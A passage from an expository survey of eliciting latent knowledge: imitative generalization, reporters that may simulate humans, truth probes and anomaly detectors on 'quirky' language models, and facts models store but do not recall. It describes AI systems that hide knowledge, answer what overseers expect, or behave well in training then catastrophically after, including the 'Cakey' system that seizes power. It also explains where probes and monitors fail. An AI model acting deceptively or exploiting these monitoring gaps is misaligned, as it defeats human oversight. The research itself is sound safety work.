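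Z could instead list which ten of the twenty plans went wrong. A reader of the list would predict every outcome with certainty, so the loss on the data would be zero. But a person who expects failures 1% of the time must consider this exact list as improbable as the outcomes it describes, which adds a penalty of 46.2 nats. The total is the same as with no statement at all, and the list doesn't help predict the outcome of a twenty-first plan. With a coherent prior, then, a statement can improve the score only by being general, not by memorising single cases. Real people are bad at judging the probability of long conjunctions, however, and if they overestimated the list's probability, Z could fill up with such details.

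The prior also decides between general statements that fit equally well. If all twenty plans ran at night, and every other plan in the records ran by day without trouble, then "The camera fails half the time at night" would predict the records as well as the statement about X. A neural network might learn either one. People who know that cameras usually work at night might give the statement about darkness a prior penalty of 22 nats, and the statement about X would then score 7 nats better. The choice matters for a daytime plan with X, because the statement about X implies a 50% risk of failure and the statement about darkness implies 1%.

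Christiano also lets Z express uncertainty. For example, Z might give only a range for the failure rate, such as 40% to 60%. "Prior(Z)" then stands for a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Z and what people believed before. If people thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely once they accepted that X matters, the penalty would be ln 5, or 1.6 nats, for narrowing the rate to this range and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for narrowing it to within half a percentage point of 50%. Readers of either version would give each plan a 50% chance of camera failure, so the vaguer version scores better.

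### From the records to new plans

Once the search has selected a Z, people read it and forecast the outcomes of a random sample of plans from D\*. A model trained to imitate these forecasts then makes the forecasts for the remaining plans. Because the sample is random, the model only has to handle plans like those it was trained on, while people do the harder work of applying lessons from old cases to new ones.

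This doesn't make the network safe on every plan. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that a model trained on N human answers, and then used for 10N more, could adopt a policy of giving a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10N. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need some other remedy. He claimed that without Z, people would not know which answers were bad, so they could not test for them.

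### Too much to read

A few pages of Z would not be enough to compete with a large network, or even with a person who had spent years practising on the records. Christiano therefore imagines Z as a library. Two AI models could debate what it implies about a plan, and people would read only the passages that the models cite. Alternatively, amplification could give a person AI assistants that each handle part of a question. If Z ran to trillions of words, nobody could write it all down, so another model would produce any passage on request. Christiano doubts that plain text would work at this size, and prefers a structure in which each item unpacks into slightly simpler ones until a person can read them. The search would then directly produce a compact code instead of text, and the model would generate the structure from that code.

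In the comments he moved further from the idea of Z as text. He came to expect a competitive Z to be about the same size as a trained network's weights and to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", because those weights already summarise what the network learned from the data. He thought this would be really hard to achieve and might only restate the original problem.

One version of the proposal makes Z a network with written notes on its parts, such as "this unit is active when something has corrupted the camera". People can then use the network without working through its arithmetic, but they have to judge whether the notes are true. If the unit responds to darkness instead, the false note doesn't worsen Z's fit to the twenty night-time plans. It can only lower Z's prior, and only if people can tell from the wiring that the note is wrong. Judging the notes on a large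 network takes the same skill as interpreting the network.

Christiano warns that finding Z could also be much harder than fitting a network directly to the records, and that f has a harder task than an ordinary predictor because its forecasts must change correctly with Z. He suggests that f need only be accurate for texts close to the current draft. People could also propose drafts and small edits, and a model that learned to make similar proposals would narrow the search. He considers these open research problems and is fairly optimistic about them.

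Better forecasts from a language model that has read a written rule would not be enough evidence for the proposal. The model may already know a lot about cameras, so its forecasts may be good for reasons that aren't in the rule, or it may interpret the rule in a way no person would. A proper test would compare its forecasts with those of people who had read the same text, and compare the text with a network trained with the same data and computation. It would also have to ask the readers about things the data don't show, because a Z that is good for forecasting might not help with those.

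### Compared with a reporter

Imitative generalization differs from the SmartVault's reporter in several ways:

| | Reporter on a predictor | Imitative generalization |
|---|---|---|
| **What the search looks for** | A translation from activations into answers | A body of background knowledge, Z |
| **Who makes the forecasts** | The predictor | People who accept Z, or a model that imitates them |
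| **What people end up knowing** | Answers about this plan | General facts that they can apply to any plan |
| **What it costs** | The predictor, which exists anyway, plus the translation | A search that may cost more than training the predictor, plus human judgments of many drafts |

Another example from Christiano and colleagues shows how different the results can be. People believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI system uses the concept of viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. The reporter should say there was miasma, because something real made the guests fall ill together and "miasma" is the only word people have for it. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the theory of miasma isn't detailed enough to settle many cases. Neither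 answer tells people about viruses, which they could learn about from a good Z and might then use to prevent the next outbreak.

However, people who had adopted the theory of viruses might no longer know how to answer the old question about miasma. This would do little harm, because the miasma theory was wrong, but losing the concept of a diamond or of a living person would be much more serious.

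### Knowledge without diamonds

Christiano and colleagues' report includes imitative generalization as a way to get better training answers for a reporter. If the search found the unknown fact about transistors and people adopted it, they could use it to operate the vault and correctly label attacks that rely on it. A reporter that imitated less informed people would then get those cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the search as much computation as training the original predictor would have needed, and assume for the sake of argument that it succeeds.

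This only helps if Z adds to what people already believe and leaves ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The data term doesn't require that, because it measures only how well people predict the footage. Suppose a rival Z describes the vault without objects, using unfamiliar quantities that follow unfamiliar rules. People find it so implausible that it starts 1,000 nats behind, but its readers predict each clip 0.01 nats better. It catches up after 100,000 clips, and after a billion it is almost ten million nats ahead. Its readers could predict very well what footage any plan would produce and still have no idea whether the diamond would be there.

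This is another ontology mismatch, this time between people's concepts and those in Z. The best Z might even use the word "diamond" to refer to something else. Christiano and colleagues think this would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed.

They describe several forms a mismatch could take. One, which they find useful to picture but unlikely, is an AI system that thinks in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. A system might also work at a higher level than people do, and forecast the long-term course of a society from principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the system's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. They note that researchers can recognise some computations inside large language models but can't recognise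 many others.

People could still study the new model and work out what it is about. In another thought experiment from Christiano and colleagues, aliens who simulate our universe give us the simulation's code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. People might need only a few years to match parts of the code to familiar things, whereas discovering the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands. The right match might be obvious once they found it.

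Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on this, so they look for a procedure that would identify the right match in any model. Without one, the owners have a model that makes excellent predictions but no dependable way to ask it about the diamond. If they trained a reporter for the new model, they might again get a human simulator, which would return them to the original problem even though they had all the relevant general knowledge.

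It would be easier to let Z contain only narrow additions, such as the behaviour of transistors, and forbid changes to how it describes everyday objects. Christiano and colleagues mention the hope that narrow additions will be enough, but set it aside because they want a method that still works if broad, incomprehensible models are far more useful. That is sensible for worst-case research, but the owner of a real vault might well accept somewhat worse forecasts in exchange for a Z that still mentions diamonds.

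### Searching for the translation

The search could also look for the translation itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest this for reporters that usually translate honestly but sometimes take shortcuts. A penalty on computation might produce a reporter that looks for evidence that the diamond is safe, but also answers "safe" as soon as it can predict that people will believe this. The shortcut saves time in training but fails when a thief has tampered with the camera. The reporter would still contain a correct translation, because the shortcut alone would not have scored as well.

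The owners would ask a person with AI assistance to get the best possible score under the same penalty, instead of training such a reporter directly. They would search for information that helps the person do this. The information might include the translation and the shortcuts separately. When the owners wanted a true answer, the person would use the translation and leave out the shortcuts.

Here imitative generalization produces a general rule for reading activations, which people then apply to one plan at a time. The method needs penalties strong enough that most bad reporters would have to contain a correct translation. Christiano and colleagues think they could plausibly design such penalties, but put the chance below 50%. Putting the translation and the shortcuts into a form that people can use may also take more resources than training a network that mixes them together.

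### The cake plan

Christiano and colleagues combine general and case-specific knowledge in a deliberately silly example. Suppose that the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI system is to have it bake cakes and to score each one from 1 to 10 for taste. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually seizes power and forces people to give all its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. The plan is to acquire Cakey's skills and knowledge without creating Cakey:

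1. Imitative generalization searches for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The best instructions may be opaque, for instance "run this physics simulation", with no explanation of what the simulation contains.
2. A solution to ELK connects whatever the simulation represents to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. The assisted person uses both to score predicted futures. A future scores well if people are safe, still have choices open to them, and can leave the larger decisions to their wiser successors.
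4. A model learns to give the same scores, and these become the reward for training a new system, which the report calls Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

A person without the general knowledge needed to bake the cakes could not compete with Cakey. Scoring a future, however, takes answers about that one future. Christiano and colleagues expect the scoring to need only mundane facts, so narrow elicitation would be enough. They think much of the difficulty of the whole plan lies in connecting the simulation to human concepts.

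Cakey is worth avoiding because its knowledge comes with a goal. Training might produce a system that chooses actions for their consequences and behaves well only because doing so helps it achieve its goal later. Good training scores would not reveal this. Christiano had this danger in mind when he began looking for ways to "learn what the agent knows" instead of learning the agent itself. People could then use that knowledge for their own purposes.

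A related argument from Christiano and colleagues suggests that knowledge might be easier to find than an agent that uses it. Suppose a trained network contains a model of the world and a procedure that uses the model to choose plans. A full description of the network includes the model, so the model alone should be simpler to describe. If a person with AI assistance could use the model as effectively as the network does, the search would not need to find the planning procedure. This argument is not a proof, because a shorter description is not always easier to find, and a person may need the model in a much longer form than the one the network uses.

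The last step of the cake plan trains a new agent on the improved reward, which brings back some of the danger. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this agent could behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards, even if every earlier step worked. They expect the techniques that solve ELK to help here too, because both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

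Ontology mismatch also limits what people can do with an agent's knowledge. An agent might care about something that is simple in its own model, such as the numbers a sensor records. People who had the whole model could see that a plan would produce the right numbers but still not know whether the plan would kill them.

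## Reading the answer from activations: probes on quirky language models

The SmartVault's reporter is a thought experiment, but researchers can build a much simpler reporter for a real language model. A linear probe takes the activations h(x) that the model forms on input x, usually at one layer and one token, and turns them into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

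Here w·h(x) is a weighted sum of the activations, b shifts the sum up or down, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false. They then choose the w and b that best separate the true statements from the false ones, without changing the model's own weights.

The vector h(x) comes from one case, while w and b are fitted to many cases. Like the translation in the SmartVault's reporter, w and b amount to a general claim about how the model encodes truth, and that claim can be wrong.

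### A probe in two dimensions

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first tracks whether a statement is true, and the second whether the model is about to call it true. At a middle layer, when the model answers correctly, true statements give (3, 1) and false ones give (−3, −1). Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, puts three times as much weight on the first number as on the second. With w = (0.6, 0.2) and b = 0, a true statement scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that it is true.

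In a context where the model answers wrongly, a true statement that it is about to call false gives (3, −1). The score is 1.6 and the probability is 0.83, so the probe is still right.

At a late layer, where the model prepares its output, the sizes might be reversed. True statements would give (1, 3) during training, and the fitted weights would be (0.2, 0.6). This probe does exactly as well on the training statements. But in the new context the true statement gives (1, −3), so the score is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17, because the late probe has learned what the model will say. We can't tell the two probes apart using the training data, just as we can't tell a direct translator from a human simulator using the owners' labelled footage.

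### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023, revised 2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested which kind of probe results from training. They built 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, each with one set of correct answers and another that follows a plausible but faulty rule. For addition, the faulty rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. For questions about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, it checks whether the city is east of Greenwich. They then fine-tuned eight language models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples), with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and by the faulty rule when it contains "Bob".

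Alice's prompts stand for cases where the overseer can trust the output, and Bob's for cases where the output is wrong. Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, for instance by the size of the smaller number in a sum, and called the bottom quarter easy and the top quarter hard. In the main test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. An overseer would likewise have labels for simple, honest cases and need answers about difficult, dishonest ones.

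They compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three use the activations at the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, and difference-in-means, which points w from the average false example to the average true one. The other four use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question that end in opposite answers. Two of these need no labels.

The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe has true and false the wrong way round. From this Mallen and colleagues compute the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

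share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's questions, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained to give correct answers on Alice's questions. On hard questions, these average 0.53 and 0.87. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, with an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the training questions covered all levels of difficulty, so that the change from Alice to Bob was the only difference between training and testing. In the harder test, where difficulty also changed, the other supervised probes recovered between 60% and 72% of the gap, and both unsupervised probes recovered 54%.

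So the models mostly kept a representation of the right answer while giving the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, and even at the final layer it separated true from false almost as well as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867).

The choice of layer mattered in much the same way as in the two-dimensional example. Early layers carried little information, probes from middle layers kept tracking the truth, and probes from later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. An overseer can't choose the layer by testing probes on Bob's questions, because the overseer doesn't have the correct answers to them. Mallen and colleagues therefore use only the training distribution, and choose the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above chance of 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they use the first layer to reach 0.88.

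The result was less stable when the wording varied. With at least ten styles of prompt, the average share for one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 63% to 41%. It recovered to 61% when every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct. A bigger worry is that these models track the truth on the questions that supply the labels. Mallen and colleagues point out that another model might always use a mechanism that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check, and their experiment does not test for that.

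### Worked out or looked up

A model has to work out whether 4,127 + 388 = 4,515 while it reads the problem, but it has to recall where Nairobi is from what it learned in training. Probes would be of limited use if they could read only one of these kinds of answer. The 12 datasets allow a rough comparison of the two. The table gives the share of the gap that logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered.

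| Dataset | Where the answer comes from | Easy Alice to hard Bob | Alice to Bob, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | Recalled from the weights | 92% | 91% |
| Addition | Computed for the case | 81% | 92% |
| Subtraction | Computed for the case | 49% | 94% |
| Multiplication | Computed for the case | 88% | 90% |
| Addition modulo 113 | Computed for the case | 73% | 71% |
| Squaring | Computed for the case | 75% | 80% |
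| Sentiment of a review | Judged from the text supplied | 92% | 92% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Judged from the text supplied | 86% | 98% |

Hemisphere is the only recall dataset with a usable result, so we can't conclude much from recall's slightly better figures in the first column of percentages. The models had trouble learning Bob's errors about capitals and authors, which left hardly any gap between floor and ceiling to recover. On hard questions about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so the computed shares are meaningless (−103%, for example). A fourth recall dataset, on city populations, was excluded because all its easy examples had the same answer.

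The absence of a drop for hemisphere may also be because the "hard" cities were no harder than the others. Mallen and colleagues counted small cities as hard, but city population did not predict how well the models did. In subtraction, by contrast, almost all of the loss appears only with the move from easy to hard problems. The unsupervised probes did somewhat better on most of the arithmetic than on hemispheres, which points in the opposite direction. These data therefore show no reliable difference.

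One reason not to expect a large difference is that once a question has called up a stored fact, that fact is in the activations, just as a computed sum is. A probe cannot read facts that are stored in the weights but that the model does not recall.

### Flagging the exception

Activations can also show that a model is handling a case unusually, even if nobody can read its answer. Christiano proposed this approach in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The overseer collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and finds an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear. When the model predicts the same for a new plan, the overseer checks whether that explanation also covers the new prediction.

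Suppose the normal explanation is that the camera keeps picking up light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer holds because the atoms are different. This design falls between reading one case and extracting general knowledge. It needs a general account of normal processing, but only to flag single cases, and people never have to understand the account. However, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

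Mallen and colleagues tried a statistical substitute. They trained a probe at every layer and recorded all the scores for each of Alice's easy questions. To these lists they fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ. A new list v gets the Mahalanobis distance

d = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)),

which measures how unusual v is, given how the scores normally vary together. Take the middle and late probes from the two-dimensional example, and say that on honest cases each score has mean 0 and variance 4, with a correlation of 0.9. An honest true statement scores (2, 2) and is at distance 1.0. The statement that the model is about to deny scores (1.6, −1.6) and is at distance 3.6. Neither score is odd on its own, but the disagreement between them is.

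The best of these detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's. But every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. To prevent this, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared among the trusted examples. Detection became harder on nearly every dataset.

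In this version, the detectors do seem to work better on computed answers than on recalled ones, at least for one model. On Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets but 0.49, which is chance, on city populations, even though the model had learned Bob's errors there. On Mistral 7B, the average for populations was 0.91. The population data were badly unbalanced, since the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy cities and "no" for all the hard ones, so the low figure may have little to do with recall. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes use would need better ones.

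The detectors responded to how the model reached its answer, even when the answer was correct. In Mistral, a Mahalanobis detector on activations scored 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer and 0.79 where it doesn't. Christiano wanted a detector to respond this way, but it means the detector would also flag correct answers.

### Probes without labels

Since people can't label the cases that matter most, a probe that needs no labels would be very useful. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the two unsupervised methods in the quirky experiments, relies on the idea that a model's beliefs should obey the laws of probability. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", let x⁺ be the version that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ the version that ends in "No". CCS looks for the probe that minimises

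Σ [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that this is far too weak a test of knowledge. Take any yes-or-no feature g of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with g equal to 1 or 0. Set p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The first term is then (g − g)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. A probe that detects an even number of letters therefore gets a perfect score. The theorem doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the team also ran experiments.

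The researchers used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the unsupervised probes learned to tell whether a review was positive. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points, often with 100% accuracy. Plots of the activations still showed a difference between positive and negative reviews, but the difference between the two words was larger.

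A more realistic version added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion. This resembles the worry about the human simulator, since a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches for a consistent set of beliefs to turn up the beliefs of simulated characters too.

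In the quirky models, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. An unsupervised method should be able to train on all the questions, but doing so cut this to 15%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gain nothing from not using labels. But they also found that CCS probes that worked well on the training questions rarely copied Bob, which would be a valuable property in a supervised method.

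### How far a truth direction carries

Researchers hope that a truth probe can use one weight vector w for every subject. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for three models generally failed on tasks other than the one they were trained for, and the weight vectors for different tasks mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper calls such directions nearly orthogonal, which is a loose description, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. Still, probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned.

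The trouble is partly due to which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of those facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from middle layers worked on both the simple facts and their negations.

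*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also reports that some apparent failures of truth probes are better than they look. It compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement. When trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the wording classifier scores 0.00, presumably because the number pairs that make the first sentence true make the second false. A published probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 on this test, which is poor compared with chance but far above the wording classifier's score. The corresponding probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it may have learned little more than wording.

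*Rift* (2026) reports that a lie detector transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. The experiment used 12 facts per subject, one small model and a single format, so it is weak evidence about harder changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a broader range of cases with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on those five. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was much better in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. One probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them.

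A general truth direction therefore seems to exist, at least in that model, but training on one kind of example doesn't reliably find it. The SmartVault's owners could find the direction by labelling every kind of deception in advance, but they can't label the attack that uses a fact about transistors they don't know.

### What a model can put into words

A probe answers one question that someone chose beforehand. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, accept any question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a reader that needs no question at all. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer l they compute

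J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t],

the average effect that a small change in the activations at token t has on the final layer at that token or a later one, t′. The average runs over a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying the activations from one case by J_l, and passing the result through the model's normal output step, gives a ranked list of words.

When Claude Opus 4.5 is given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model writes only 49. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the lens shows both computed and recalled intermediate steps, and the model uses those steps. The lens works from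 roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, which fits the finding that middle layers worked well in the quirky models.

The lens can express only a small part of the activations in words, never more than 10% of their variance, but that part controls what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues took the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport it had chosen, and split it into this verbalizable part and the rest. Swapping the verbalizable part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, which held about 93% of the variance.

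The model also uses information that it isn't ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" component with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what the language was, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when its task was to continue the passage. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at many points in the same text, and changing them changed the answer.

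For ELK, this means the words in the lens are not a full record of what the model knows about a case. A predictor that only has to forecast footage might account for tampering without the tampering appearing in the lens, just as the language model keeps track of line lengths. A direct question might bring the tampering into the verbalizable part, as it did with the line lengths, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test models that had learned to answer as a human would. A probe can search the other 90% of the activations if there are labelled examples to train it on. The lens also has entries only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a concept with no short name, such as an undiscovered transistor fault, could appear at best as scattered related words.

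## Facts stored in the weights that the model does not recall

Probes and lenses read what a model has computed from the current input, and that computation uses only a small part of the knowledge in the weights. Some of the unused knowledge may matter to the case. Suppose the vault's predictor has learned that pattern X corrupts the camera, but doesn't use this fact in its forward pass on a plan that contains X. The activations then show no sign of the danger, so the owners could read them with perfect accuracy and still lose the diamond.

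### One fact in four states

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. One of the facts was that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. A fact like this can be in four states:

- Stored: the weights hold it in some form.
- Retrievable: some prompt that doesn't give the answer away gets the model to produce it. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" worked with GPT-4.
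- Retrieved: it is in the activations during the forward pass that we are interested in. GPT-4 could not answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", so it probably did not retrieve the fact there, although the fact was retrievable.
- Stated: the model writes it. Berglund and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals. If so, the model could have retrieved "Tom Cruise" and still declined to answer.

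A model's output alone doesn't show whether the model failed to retrieve a fact or retrieved it and withheld it. Reading the activations could show which happened, but if the model didn't retrieve the fact, they could not show whether it is stored in the weights or was never learned.

However many prompts fail to elicit a fact, the model may still be able to retrieve it, and one successful prompt would prove that it can. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that was trained on facts one after another and later failed every test question about some of them. Yet plain sentences stating those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training, so the facts had not been erased. The model mostly answered the failed questions with the newest fact instead.

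Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common the problem is by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to a missing name and asked for the name. This tests retrieval with a very helpful prompt, so it may miss some stored facts. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they didn't write out any reasoning first.

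Rare facts were the most likely to be stored but not recalled. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A model might store a fact such as an obscure flaw in a camera's memory and then fail to use it.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

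The usual account of recall dates from 2021 to 2023. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Researchers proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as a memory. If x is the representation of a token, the layer adds to it

m = Σₖ σ(uₖ · x) vₖ,

where the "keys" uₖ and "values" vₖ are weights. In the simplest version, σ(s) is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one key responds to pattern X and its value means "corrupts the camera". If uₖ · x = 2, the layer adds 2vₖ to the representation, and later layers can use it. If uₖ · x = −1, the layer adds nothing.

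In that second case, we could replace vₖ with any other vector without changing any activations on this plan. No device that reads only those activations could then distinguish a predictor that had learned the fact from one that hadn't. Real models spread facts over many units, and many models use a smoother σ, so the separation is rarely this clean.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers first add attributes to the representation of the last token of the subject, "Beats Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use this information to extract "Apple"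 from the enriched representation of the subject. When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

The enrichment brings up much more than the answer. At a late layer of GPT-2, the representation of "Iron Man" pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For a typical subject, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This is a loose measure, since "Bangkok" was among the top words for Sukarno, the Indonesian president. But it suggests that a name can bring many stored facts into the activations, including ones the model doesn't need to predict the next word.

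Later work has corrected parts of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that in Qwen-type models the facts are concentrated more in attention. Researchers also commonly checked where a fact was stored by editing the weights there and taking a successful edit as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better. Finding the component that the model uses to recall a fact therefore doesn't tell an engineer where to change the fact.

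### Answers that the model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowing a fact as ranking right answers above wrong ones. Let S(q, a) be any score that uses the model to judge whether a is a correct answer to question q. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one correct answer a and one plausible wrong answer ã, that the score puts in the right order:

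K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs).

External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

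The bus in one of their questions, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
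| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all its scores are below 0.5. Someone who showed it only "Volvo Buses" and treated any score below 0.5 as a "no" would have rejected the right answer.

The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The internal score beat the best external one for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled answers to other questions, which may account for part of the difference.

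For each question, Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers from the model. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, which also ruled out other wordings of the right answer, the figure was 7.2%.

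The probe scored each candidate answer using a forward pass on the question and that answer together. When it scored "Volvo Buses", those words were already in the input and could have helped the model recall what it had stored about the bus. While the model was writing "BMW", the right answer may not have been in the activations at all. The experiment therefore shows that the model had stored the fact and could recall it with the right cue, but not that it had retrieved the fact when it answered wrongly. An overseer can use the probe to find the right answer only if that answer is among the candidates. Choosing the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while adding the true answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

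### One fact or several

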